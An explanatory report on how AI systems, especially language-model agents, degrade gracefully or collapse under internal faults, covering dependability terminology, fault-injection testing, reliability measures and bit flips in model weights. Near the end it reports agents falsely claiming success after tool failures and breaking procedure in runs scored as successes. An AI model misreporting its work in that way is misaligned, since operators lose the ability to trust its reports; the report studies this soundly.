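# Graceful degradation and catastrophic failure in AI systems with internal faults

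## Faults, errors and failures, and what it means to degrade gracefully

A system degrades gracefully if it keeps providing a reduced but usable service after part of it breaks, with a loss in proportion to the damage. In a catastrophic failure, or collapse, the loss is far out of proportion to the damage, such as when the whole service stops or the system takes a harmful action. Aircraft makers, nuclear power companies and railways wanted computers that degraded gracefully decades before language models came into use. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have the same need because their memory chips, processors, networks and programs can also break while the system is running.

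According to *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter from MLSysBook, machine learning systems often keep running and return wrong answers when they fail, whereas conventional software often crashes or shows an error message. This happens because a network turns almost any set of numbers into an output of the usual form, and its arithmetic includes no check that the numbers are correct.

### The parts that can break

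Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions arranged in layers. Its weights are stored numbers learned in training, when a program adjusted them to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. A large language model is a network with billions of weights that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word should come next. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. A damaged weight affects every request until someone reloads a clean copy, whereas a damaged activation affects only the request in progress, though in a language model it can affect every later word of that answer.

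The arithmetic runs on accelerator chips, processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over several. These chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so one slow chip delays the others. A serving queue is software that collects users' requests and sends them to the chips in batches. It smooths out short bursts, but if requests keep arriving faster than the chips can finish them, the queue grows and users wait longer.

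An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, the model's output names a tool and how to use it, and the software runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A tool can be any program, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such systems change records, workflows and machinery with little or no human approval per step. An agent's mistake can therefore delete a file, while a chatbot's would only produce a bad paragraph. The agent's working memory is the history that the software passes to the model at each step, often together with notes in files. When the history outgrows the available space on a long task, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers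 call compaction. Some systems run many agents at once and let them send each other messages.

### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary for faults, errors and failures comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the outcome of a standardising effort that began in 1980. The paper defines a service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure as the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires somebody to decide where the cause lies.

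Suppose a network reads the amounts on scanned invoices, and one of its weights is 0.5, stored in memory as 32 bits. A stray particle hits the chip and flips one of those bits. This flip is the fault. If the flipped bit is the top bit of the exponent, the field that sets the number's scale, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This wrong value is the error. Users can't notice it until an invoice arrives. The network then multiplies by the damaged weight, and the resulting huge activations swamp the correct ones in layer after layer. The system fails when the program returns a wrong amount.

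A flip in the lowest bit of the same weight would have changed 0.5 to roughly 0.50000006, and the amount would almost certainly have come out right. Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons why an error may never become a failure. The system may never use the faulty state, or may overwrite it before using it. The system may also contain redundancy, whether deliberate or accidental, and they remark that it is hard to build a system without any. Neural networks have plenty of accidental redundancy, but experiments are needed to find out how far one can rely on it.

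A fault can also lie dormant. If the software around an agent mishandles empty replies from tools, the fault does no harm until a tool returns one. A long record of good service is therefore weak evidence that a system contains no faults.

The chain repeats at the next level up. When the invoice reader returns a wrong amount, its failure is a fault for the agent that pays the bills. The agent then holds the wrong figure in its working memory, which is an error, and makes the wrong payment, which is a failure. So the same event can be a failure or a fault, depending on where one draws the system boundary.

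### Where the system ends

Where we draw the system's boundary matters most for agents. When a server that runs an agent's search tool goes down, the fault is external to the language model, whose weights and chips still work correctly. But it is internal to the deployed system, which includes the model and the software, tools, memory and machines that deliver the service. We use "system" to mean the deployed system because that is what users depend on. If it meant only the model, most of what goes wrong with agents would not count as an internal fault.

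In this report, a fault requires a part that stops working as its makers intended or that they built with a defect, such as a bug in the agent's loop. Bad inputs and deliberate attacks are not faults in this sense. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white trailer that its vision system had not distinguished from a bright sky. MLSysBook uses the crash to show how dangerous silent failures can be. By that account, the crash did not involve a fault as defined here, because the network worked as built, though it was not good enough.

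The distinction between internal and external faults is not sharp. Avižienis and colleagues class radiation as an external fault because it originates outside the machine, but they point out that an external fault usually does harm only where it meets an internal weakness, such as missing shielding. In this report, a particle strike counts as internal because the damage is in the system's own memory. If an attacker flipped the same bit on purpose, the network would behave the same way, but an attacker picks the bits that do the most harm.

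### How long a fault lasts and what form it takes

Engineers sort faults by duration. St. Olaf College's course notes *Fault tolerance* define a transient fault as one that occurs once and does not recur, an intermittent fault as one that vanishes and comes back, and a permanent fault as one that continues until someone repairs the component. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" differently, for both transient physical faults and software bugs too elusive to reproduce. The right remedy depends on duration, because retrying cures a transient fault but only adds load when the fault is permanent.

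Intermittent faults are the hardest to diagnose because the component may pass every test. MLSysBook describes a case at Facebook in which a query system checked the size of each compressed file before unpacking it. A fault occasionally made that check return zero for a good file, but the same computation gave the right size at other times. When the check returned zero, the unpacking failed and entries went missing from the output database. This was conventional data-processing software, so silent failures also occur outside machine learning, though they are more common within it.

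A second classification sorts failures by form. A message may never arrive, arrive too late to be useful, or arrive on time with the wrong content. Karim and colleagues built their model of agents with attackers in mind, and its failure modes include the same three forms, as omission, delay and corruption. Wrong content is much harder to notice than a missing or late reply. A receiver needs only a clock to notice that a reply is missing or late, although it can't tell which, because a dead server and a slow one look the same after ten seconds of waiting. To notice a wrong value, the receiver needs some independent idea of the right one, which it seldom has if it needed to ask.

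### How a broken component behaves

Whether the rest of a system can cope with a broken part depends largely on what that part does next. The most convenient behaviour is fail-stop, which Schlichting and Schneider (1983) described in *Fail-Stop Processors*: the processor halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. In *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), Schneider split this into three requirements: the processor halts instead of passing on a wrong result, every other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives and stays readable so that another processor can pick up the work.

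Drop the second requirement and the component is fail-silent. Lecture notes from UNSW, the Australian university, put the distinction in terms of the clients: after a fail-stop they can tell that the server has halted, and after a fail-silent crash they do not know. The term invites confusion. A fail-silent component sends nothing. A silent failure, as the phrase is used in writing on machine learning and from here on, is one that gives no error signal, and usually the component is sending a great deal, all of it plausible. (For Avižienis and colleagues a "silent failure" is the first of these, no output at all.)

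Schneider observed that real processors lack all three fail-stop properties and that most are not even good approximations. His remedy is redundancy. To behave like a fail-stop processor through up to *k* failures, a system runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps 2*k* + 1 copies of the stored data. For one failure, that means two processors running the program and three holding the data. If the two running the program issue different values to be stored, the system halts them both. Stopping needs less hardware than carrying on because the system does not have to determine which value was right. No finite amount of hardware gives a complete guarantee, since enough failures will also disable the checks.

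At the other extreme, a component with arbitrary, or Byzantine, behaviour may do anything, including sending different values to different receivers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which describes generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Three generals cannot reliably agree if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. But by the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 really was ordered to retreat, he has to retreat, and then two loyal officers do opposite things. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the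 majority. In general, tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

Engineers generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed otherwise. Digital signatures, which stop a component from misreporting what another one sent, reduce the requirement to 2*n* + 1 processors for *n* faults.

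A component can be Byzantine, in the full technical sense, without malice. An agent with a corrupted memory that gives two colleagues different figures for the same quantity is one example. Adding voters does not always help, because the required number of voters assumes a limit on how many components fail together. Copies of one language model with the same defect can all give the same wrong answer, which makes the majority wrong. Avižienis and colleagues say of software in general that identical copies protect against hardware that fails independently, but that a reproducible design fault calls for versions that different people designed in different ways.

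### What can come of a fault

The same fault can have several outcomes. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, some in foreign currencies, and the server that supplies its exchange rates stops responding.

| Outcome | What happens | What is lost | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | A second rate server answers instead | Nothing | The operator, if the software logs the switch |
| Reduced service, signalled | The agent pays the domestic invoices and lists the others as waiting | Part of the work | Users and operator |
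| Successful repair | The software restarts the server and the agent asks again | A few minutes | The operator, and users who notice the delay |
| Safe stop | The agent halts before the next payment and saves a record of those already made | All further work | Users and operator |
| Silent wrong result | The model's output supplies an outdated rate, and the agent pays at that rate | Money, a little more with each invoice | Nobody, until someone checks the accounts |
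| Collapse | Hundreds of agents repeat their requests without pause and overload the payment service | The whole service | Everybody, too late |

These outcomes differ in how much is lost and in whether anyone can tell, and we need to consider both. On the first morning, a silent wrong result has cost a few cents, while a safe stop would have lost a day's work, so the silent result looks harmless if we consider only the size of the loss. Visibility alone doesn't distinguish a collapse from an orderly reduction, since both are easy to notice. Karim and colleagues include both factors in their model. They label each condition of an agent, from safe to catastrophic, as observable or not, and add a separate penalty for time that a system spends degraded and poorly observed. This penalty seems right, since the loss from an unnoticed fault depends on how long it goes on.

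Whether "anyone can tell" also depends on who is looking. Masking is ideal for users but slightly dangerous for operators, because it can conceal a gradual and "eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", as Avižienis and colleagues warn. The company with two rate servers now has only one working, and if nobody reads the log, the next fault will come as a surprise. Detectors can also miss a failure or report one that never happened, and staff who have seen enough false alarms stop reading them.

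Safe shutdown is hard to classify because it ends the service completely, but few engineers would call it a collapse. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as the far end of a range of degraded modes that begins with minor reductions in service. This classification works as long as stopping does no harm, which is easier to ensure for a program that drafts letters than for a robot carrying a load.

They also define catastrophe differently, calling a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the service's normal benefit. The definition at the start of this section instead compares the loss with the fault. If one flipped bit takes a recipe chatbot offline for a day, the failure is minor by their definition and a collapse by the other. Comparing loss with fault suits a study of how damage spreads, but it requires a way to measure the size of a fault. One can count dead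 chips, but there is no obvious unit for a single false sentence in an agent's memory.

Graceful degradation differs from fault tolerance, which aims to prevent failure entirely. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) note that a fault-tolerant design is correct only under an assumption about the faults, typically a limit on how many occur at once. When that assumption fails, as it sometimes does, the system departs from its specification and may become unavailable altogether. They propose specifying in advance what the system should still do in that case. The company with two rate servers has planned for the loss of one. What its agent does when both are gone is a separate decision, and if nobody has made it, the agent's behavior will depend on whatever the model outputs next.

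## How tests tell graceful degradation from collapse

To learn what its agent does without exchange rates, the company with two exchange-rate servers could wait for both to fail, or it could build a copy of the system with play money and switch off both servers in the copy. The second method is called fault injection. Testers deliberately cause a chosen fault and compare what follows with a clean run, which is the same task without the fault. They often can't wait for a fault to occur in a live system because, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong*, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous.

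### From flipped bits to missing tools

Deliberately injecting faults is a method from hardware testing, where the typical fault is a flipped bit. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a test bench that applies it to self-driving software. One computer simulates the road and traffic, while the driving software runs on a real embedded computer. Two tools, LLFI for the main processor and NVBitFI for the graphics processor, flip chosen bits in a register, a small store for numbers the processor is working on. The wrong number then passes through perception, planning and control, and the testers check whether the car still completes its manoeuvre. A pure simulation would miss part of how the fault spreads, because the spread depends on the real chip's timing.

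Chaos engineering moved fault injection from the laboratory into production, the live service that paying customers use. Its best-known tool, Netflix's ChaosMonkey, shuts down servers at random. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a measure of the service's health, such as the video starts per second that Netflix uses, and establish its normal range. They hypothesize, for instance, that losing one server will not change that measure. They observe the service without interfering, then inject the fault and compare the two periods. If the measure changes, the error handling needs repair. According to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft have also adopted the practice.

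Experimenting on customers can reveal defects that a test copy misses, because the copy seldom has the size or traffic of the real system. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it can also corrupt data, worsen the service and lose money. Video starts per second, the measure of the system's health, combines so many customers that it hardly changes when a fault badly affects a few dozen of them. Missing such a fault may be acceptable for a film service, but it would not be for a payment service.

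Zhang and colleagues built ChaosMachine, which triggers errors inside Java programs, one error handler at a time, and classifies each handler by what follows. A handler is resilient if the program behaves as though no error had occurred, observable if users see a difference, and debuggable if the log records the error. It is silent if it fails to deliver the expected behaviour and leaves no trace. In three applications totalling 630,000 lines of code, 18 of the 339 handlers were resilient, and 34 were weak enough that they could become very hard to debug.

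With AI agents, testers usually inject faults at the boundary between the agent and whatever it calls. They mostly do so in simulated environments, since a malfunctioning agent in production may take real actions, such as sending a payment. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that wraps around an existing team of agents. It can inject faults when an agent sends or receives a message, calls a tool or calls the language model. Its fourteen faults include cutting a message short, making a tool time out and garbling a model's reply. Developers only have to mark the boundaries in their existing code. The tool records clean and faulted runs as the same tree of steps and labels the step where the fault occurred, so that testers can compare the two.

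### An experiment from start to finish

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a small, unusually careful experiment of this kind. Six models worked through 24 tasks from an existing benchmark whose simulated services include a file system, a trading interface and a travel agency.

The tester first chooses the fault's type, its location, its intensity (how many calls fail, or how far a value shifts) and its persistence (how long it lasts). Kraishan placed faults between the agent and its tools and used four types: a tool that times out, a tool that disappears, a renamed parameter, and a returned value that is wrong but looks normal, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Each fault fired once, on the first suitable call after a set point in the task. These choices affect the result. A fault that fires only once favours agents that retry. On Yuan and Kurdahi's bench,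 bit flips in the control stage did more harm than flips in perception, so testing perception alone would have made the car look more robust than it was.

The timing of faults can also distort comparisons between them. Kraishan's timeouts and wrong values occurred at a median of step 2, and the missing tools and renamed parameters at step 5, because those faults could occur only when the agent called one particular tool. Comparing timeouts with wrong values is therefore less confounded by timing than comparing timeouts with missing tools.

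The next step is a clean run of the same model on the same task. It should also go through the injection software, with nothing injected, so that delays or bugs in that software aren't mistaken for effects of the fault. The test needs more than one clean run because language models rarely do the same thing twice. In Kraishan's data, two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a clean run, which is close to that baseline. Without the baseline, the timeout would appear to have caused a 40% loss. Only the missing tool clearly did damage, with 39.9% of runs matching a clean run.

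The tester then has to confirm that the fault took effect, since the agent may never call the tool it is attached to. In Kraishan's tests, the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. He dropped the trials in which the fault didn't fire, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Before collecting any data, he also ran a self-test to check that, on every task, clean runs stayed clean and each fault fired exactly once. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) writes every activation to a separate record, so testers don't have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Dropping the unexposed trials is right, but the remaining trials are not a random sample, because whether a fault fires depends partly on the agent's actions.

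The last step is to classify the outcome, which requires someone to decide where graceful degradation ends. A program can compare end states, but deciding whether an agent noticed the fault takes judgement. Kraishan scores noticing, changing plan and recovering separately. He had a language model judge whether agents noticed the fault, and labelled 100 trials by hand as a check. With three categories (no reaction, acknowledgement, explaining the problem away), his labels agreed poorly with the model's, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 with two categories, so he used those. *AgentCheck* (2026) treats its model judge's count of faults that spread as an upper bound, because the judge may overcount. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme of six classes, one of which is graceful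 degradation.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is retained performance, the score under the fault divided by the clean score:

*R* = min(*P*(fault) / *P*(clean), 1)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's accuracy with the fault by its accuracy without it, and caps the result at 1. A system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. The cap prevents a lucky run from making a damaged system look better than an undamaged one. But it also means that random variation can only lower the score, so a system unaffected by the fault will still average slightly below 1 over repeated tests.

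Retained performance compares totals, so it can miss tasks that the fault broke if others happened to go better. Clean-conditional loss follows the individual tasks:

*L* = (tasks solved in the clean run that fail under the fault) / (tasks solved in the clean run)

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in the clean run and 54 under the fault, and only 48 of those 54 were among the original 60. Then *R* is 54/60, or 0.90, and *L* is 12/60, or 0.20. *L* is larger than 1 − *R* because the agent solved six tasks only under the fault. Those six were presumably luck, so some of the 12 losses probably were too. An agent that solves every task with an independent probability of 80% will show an *L* of about 0.20 between two clean runs. It therefore makes sense to calculate *L* for two clean runs first and attribute only the excess to the fault.

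The silent-failure rate is a simple share:

*S* = (silent failures) / (all failures)

Some studies instead divide the number of silent failures by all runs with a fault. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,722 silent failures, which were 20.7% of the failures but 15.6% of the runs. The first percentage is the chance that a failure is silent, and the second is the chance that a fault leads to a silent failure. If an engineer repairs only the noisy failures, *S* rises even though no user is worse off.

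All three measures describe one level of damage. To see how the loss grows, a tester repeats the experiment at several intensities and plots the score as a curve, *P*(λ), where λ is the intensity. On the bench that Yuan and Kurdahi use, λ can be the share of camera frames that go missing, and the score is the share of manoeuvres that the car completes:

| Frames lost | Following a car | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
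|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

When the score is plotted against fault intensity, graceful degradation appears as a gentle slope and collapse as a sudden drop past some intensity. The score for following a car declines gently. The score for overtaking falls by nearly ten points as intensity rises from 1% to 2%, then by about four for each further percent, which is steep but not a sudden drop. However, each attempt at overtaking either succeeds or fails, and the smooth curve is an average over attempts. It would look much the same if every attempt failed abruptly, each at a different intensity.

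### Two systems with the same average

Two systems can have the same average score under a fault even if one degrades gracefully and the other sometimes collapses. For example, suppose systems A and B both score 80 without a fault. With the fault, A always scores 76, while B still scores 80 in 95% of trials but scores 0 in the other 5%. B's average is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76, so both systems retain 0.95 of their fault-free performance on average.

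Measures of the worst trials distinguish A from B. One is the share of trials that score below a floor, such as half the clean score. That share is 0% for A and 5% for B. Another is the average score of the worst 5% of trials, which is 76 for A and 0 for B. The median makes B look better, since it is 80 for B and 76 for A.

Measures like these require many trials. The chance that *n* trials of B include no collapse is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three trials and 36% for twenty. It takes 59 trials to bring the chance below 5%. Agent studies often run each condition two or three times. Pooling results across tasks helps, unless the collapse happens only on certain tasks.

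The delay tests that Seyedghorban and colleagues ran with llmmas-otel show the same problem in real data. They measured amplification, the extra running time of the whole job divided by the injected delay. Their main subject was ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test a program together, on 30 tasks with five runs each. A one-second delay to one model call had a mean amplification of 48.1 and a median of 13.9. The same delay to one message had a mean of 59.2 and a median of 6.6. The message delay is therefore worse by the mean but not by the median, probably because a few very slow runs dominate the means.

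Seyedghorban and colleagues think these figures show a small delay cascading through the later steps. They may be right, but a one-second pause doesn't change the content of a message, and ChatDev's agents write something different on every run. The paper doesn't report the spread for the clean runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 48 seconds is ordinary variation. In a two-agent demonstration whose runs could vary much less, the mean amplification was 1.05 for the model delay and 1.30 for the message delay.

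Averages are most misleading when some failures do far more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm from agents as heavy-tailed, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score still has some of this problem, because it gives each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and then averages over the violations. The worst violation therefore counts only as much as four minor ones, though deleting a database can do far more than four times the harm of a minor slip.

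### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) was an early attempt to put faults into a general benchmark for agents. The paper is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026. It varies how many times in a row the agent has to succeed (*k*), how far the wording of the task departs from the original (ε), and the intensity of the faults (λ). The result is a "reliability surface", *R*(*k*, ε, λ), which is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all *k* attempts at a given wording and fault level. Raising *k* lowers the score, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

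The experiments use 20 tasks from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the end state, for example whether the reservation for the cheapest flight is confirmed and in Bob's name. Before each tool call, the injector randomly determines whether and how the call fails. The failure rate is 7.5% in the light profile, 17.5% in the medium profile and 27.5% in the heavy profile. In the medium profile, timeouts and rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) each make up a quarter of the faults, and the rest are cut-off replies, changed data formats and outdated data.

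Gupta tested two now outdated models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two kinds of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion does too, but also writes a critique of its failures before continuing. Each model ran 480 episodes with *k* = 2, three levels of rewording and two fault levels (none and medium).

The headline result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks rather than from faults, and both figures seem to pool runs with and without faults. For faults, Gupta reports a loss of 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which Gupta takes as a hint that self-criticism can make a fault worse. These counts include only explicit errors, so they leave out cut-off replies, which an agent can easily overlook.

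A further 320 episodes compared four fault conditions, with 80 episodes for each. Agents succeeded in 79 episodes with only timeouts, 78 with only cut-off replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with only rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that a mixture may help agents adapt, but the two-episode difference between those conditions is weak evidence. Even the widest gap, 79 against 75, would arise by chance about one time in five if the episodes were independent, and they are not fully independent because the same 20 tasks recur.

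The benchmark's design could show where an agent's performance drops sharply if it were run at more fault levels. The existing data cover only two levels, which isn't enough to tell whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly between them.

### What the tests miss

A score under faults depends on the mixture of faults the tester chooses. Gupta gives no source for the weights in his profiles. Iannillo and colleagues derived theirs from 57,240 discussion threads about public tool servers, and 91% of the faults in their mixture are permanent. They call it a stress profile rather than a forecast, because people seldom report faults that go away by themselves. The mixture can also leave out some types of fault altogether. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) notes that in deep learning the artificial faults covered only a fraction of the real ones,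 and it recommends building tests from observed faults. Until somebody publishes failure rates from working systems, results by type of fault are more useful than a single total.

Most of these experiments also inject only one fault per run. The company with two rate servers would pass every such test, because either server can take over for the other. Testing combinations soon requires many runs. llmmas-otel's fourteen faults make 91 pairs, even before varying where and when each fault occurs. ReliabilityBench can produce several faults in one run, but it draws each one independently. Real faults often share a cause, such as a failed network switch that disables both servers at once, so independent draws will make simultaneous faults look much rarer than they are.

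When a tool the task requires is unavailable, a benchmark that scores only the end state gives a zero both to an agent that reports the problem and stops and to one that claims to have finished. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models under ordinary instructions claimed success without evidence in 22.8% of their responses after a tool failure. The distinction also matters for the choice between systems A and B. If B's zeros are orderly stops with a clear message, many operators would prefer B to a system that is always slightly wrong.

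End states can also make an agent's performance look better than it was. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites earlier work on a customer-service benchmark in which agents broke the prescribed procedure in 27 to 78% of the runs recorded as successes.

If a test gives credit for stopping, an agent that gave up at every timeout would score very well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with this by counting a stop as the right response to a tool failure only if the tool is necessary, keeps failing and has no substitute. The tester therefore has to know, for every task and every fault, whether the agent could have completed the task another way.

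## Bit errors in a model's weights and calculations

A flipped bit is about the smallest fault an AI system can have. Its effect can range from nothing to leaving the model unable to write a sentence. How severe it is depends mostly on which bit flips and what the network then multiplies the damaged number by.

### Where bit flips come from

A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. High-energy particles, heat, noise in the supply voltage and the wear of ageing parts can all disturb the cell and flip the bit. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which become more vulnerable as manufacturers shrink the transistors and lower the voltage (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*). A flip that leaves the hardware intact is called a soft error, and writing the correct value again removes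 it. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that a flip during training can also corrupt the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list typical bit error rates, meaning the share of bits that are wrong:

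| Hardware | Bit error rate |
|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. At the lowest of these rates, roughly one in ten copies of the model would contain a flipped bit, and at the highest, each copy would contain about a million. The rates have no unit of time, so they can't be used to estimate how soon the next flip would occur.

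### How the number format limits the error

Many language models store their weights in BF16, or bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If *s*, *e* and *f* are the whole numbers in those three fields, the stored value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*/128)

For a weight of 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *f* is 0. A single flip can change the weight as follows:

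| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the second-highest exponent bit makes the weight practically zero, which effectively removes one connection from the network. Only a flip in the top exponent bit produces an absurd value. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical language model, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. If the weight was between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which turns almost every calculation that uses it into NaN.

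Other formats change the size of the error or its likelihood. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still a large error but far smaller than 10³⁸. Float32 has eight exponent bits, like bfloat16, but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 rather than one in 16. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recovered best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16. The paper attributes bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field, but float32's is just as large, so the difference in odds is a likelier reason that bfloat16 did worse than float32.

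INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, with a scale shared by a group of weights. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 1 into −127. No single flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps. Engineers usually choose the scale so that the largest weight in the group nearly fills the range, so a damaged weight is never much larger than the largest healthy one. The scale, which is normally a floating-point number, does not have this protection. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Rotated Robustness* that damage to one scale affects every weight in its group.

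### How an error travels to the output

Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of a few dozen similar blocks in a row. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Each block adds corrections to that list. The block's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part works on each token separately. A normalisation step before each part rescales the numbers in the list to a standard overall size.

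Suppose a bit flip changes one weight by Δ*W*. The network multiplies this weight by an activation *x*, so the result is wrong by *x* · Δ*W*. If *x* is close to zero, the error is small even when the weight has changed a lot. Otherwise, the error can significantly change one of the numbers that represent the token.

Normalisation divides the list by its root mean square, a kind of average size. In a list of 4,096 numbers that are each about 1, an error of 0.5 in one of them barely changes that average, and later sums dilute the error further. But if the wrong number is a million, the average size rises to 1,000,000/√4,096, or about 15,600. After the division, the wrong number is 64 and the correct ones are all less than 0.0001. The list itself still contains the million, so the same thing happens in every later block.

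Attention also shrinks some errors and enlarges others. It gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes an average weighted by those shares. Damage to a token with a small share has little effect on the average. But the shares depend exponentially on the scores, so raising one token's score by 10 multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 22,000. An error that raises a token's score can therefore give that token nearly all the weight. The model also keeps intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again, and damage in the cache can affect every later token.

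Finally, the output layer gives each possible next token a score. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, an error shows in the text only when it changes which token that is. The model then continues from the wrong token, and its answer can drift further from the correct one even after the original error is gone.

Two experiments support this explanation. Chai and colleagues measured how often a deviation in one component led to a wrong model output. The rate was roughly 3 to 6% for attention and feed-forward parts, generally below 2% for normalisation, and over 18% for the output layer of the smallest Qwen model. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in one block at a time. On a set of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.3 and 82.2% when the flipped bits were in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.2 to 80.4% when they were in one of the last three. The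 difference is small, but it is consistent with an error near the end having too few blocks left to dilute it.

Huang and colleagues also found a weak point inside the last block, the multiplication that compresses the feed-forward part's long list of numbers back to normal length. They think this compression concentrates an error, while the earlier expansion spreads it out.

### What a single flip does

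Huang and colleagues built a tool, LLMFI, that flips one bit per trial in either a weight or an activation. They tested three models in float16, with about 4 to 9 billion weights each, on 13 benchmark tasks, and ran ten trials per question for each kind of fault. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so two clean runs gave the same answer. This made it much easier to compare faulty runs with clean ones than in Kraishan's agent tests, where two clean runs often ended differently.

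The average losses were modest. For the worst combination of task and fault, the three models lost an average of 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks that required them to write out mathematics or code.

The harm from a bit flip depended on when it happened. In multiple-choice tests the first output token is the answer, so flips during the step that produced it did the most harm and later flips did almost none. On yes-or-no reading questions, a flip during that step cut Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.4% if it hit an activation, but only to 83.1% if it hit a weight. Weight flips did more harm in code writing, where the damaged weight stayed in use for the rest of the answer. Flips while the models read the prompt lowered the average score from 42.4% to 40.2% for activations and to 38.2% for weights.

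Faults also do more harm at some steps of a longer answer than at others. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one mathematics answer, the faults had almost no effect on the result at most steps, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that these two steps produced numbers or logical turning points rather than filler words. This explanation is plausible, but a single example is weak evidence for it.

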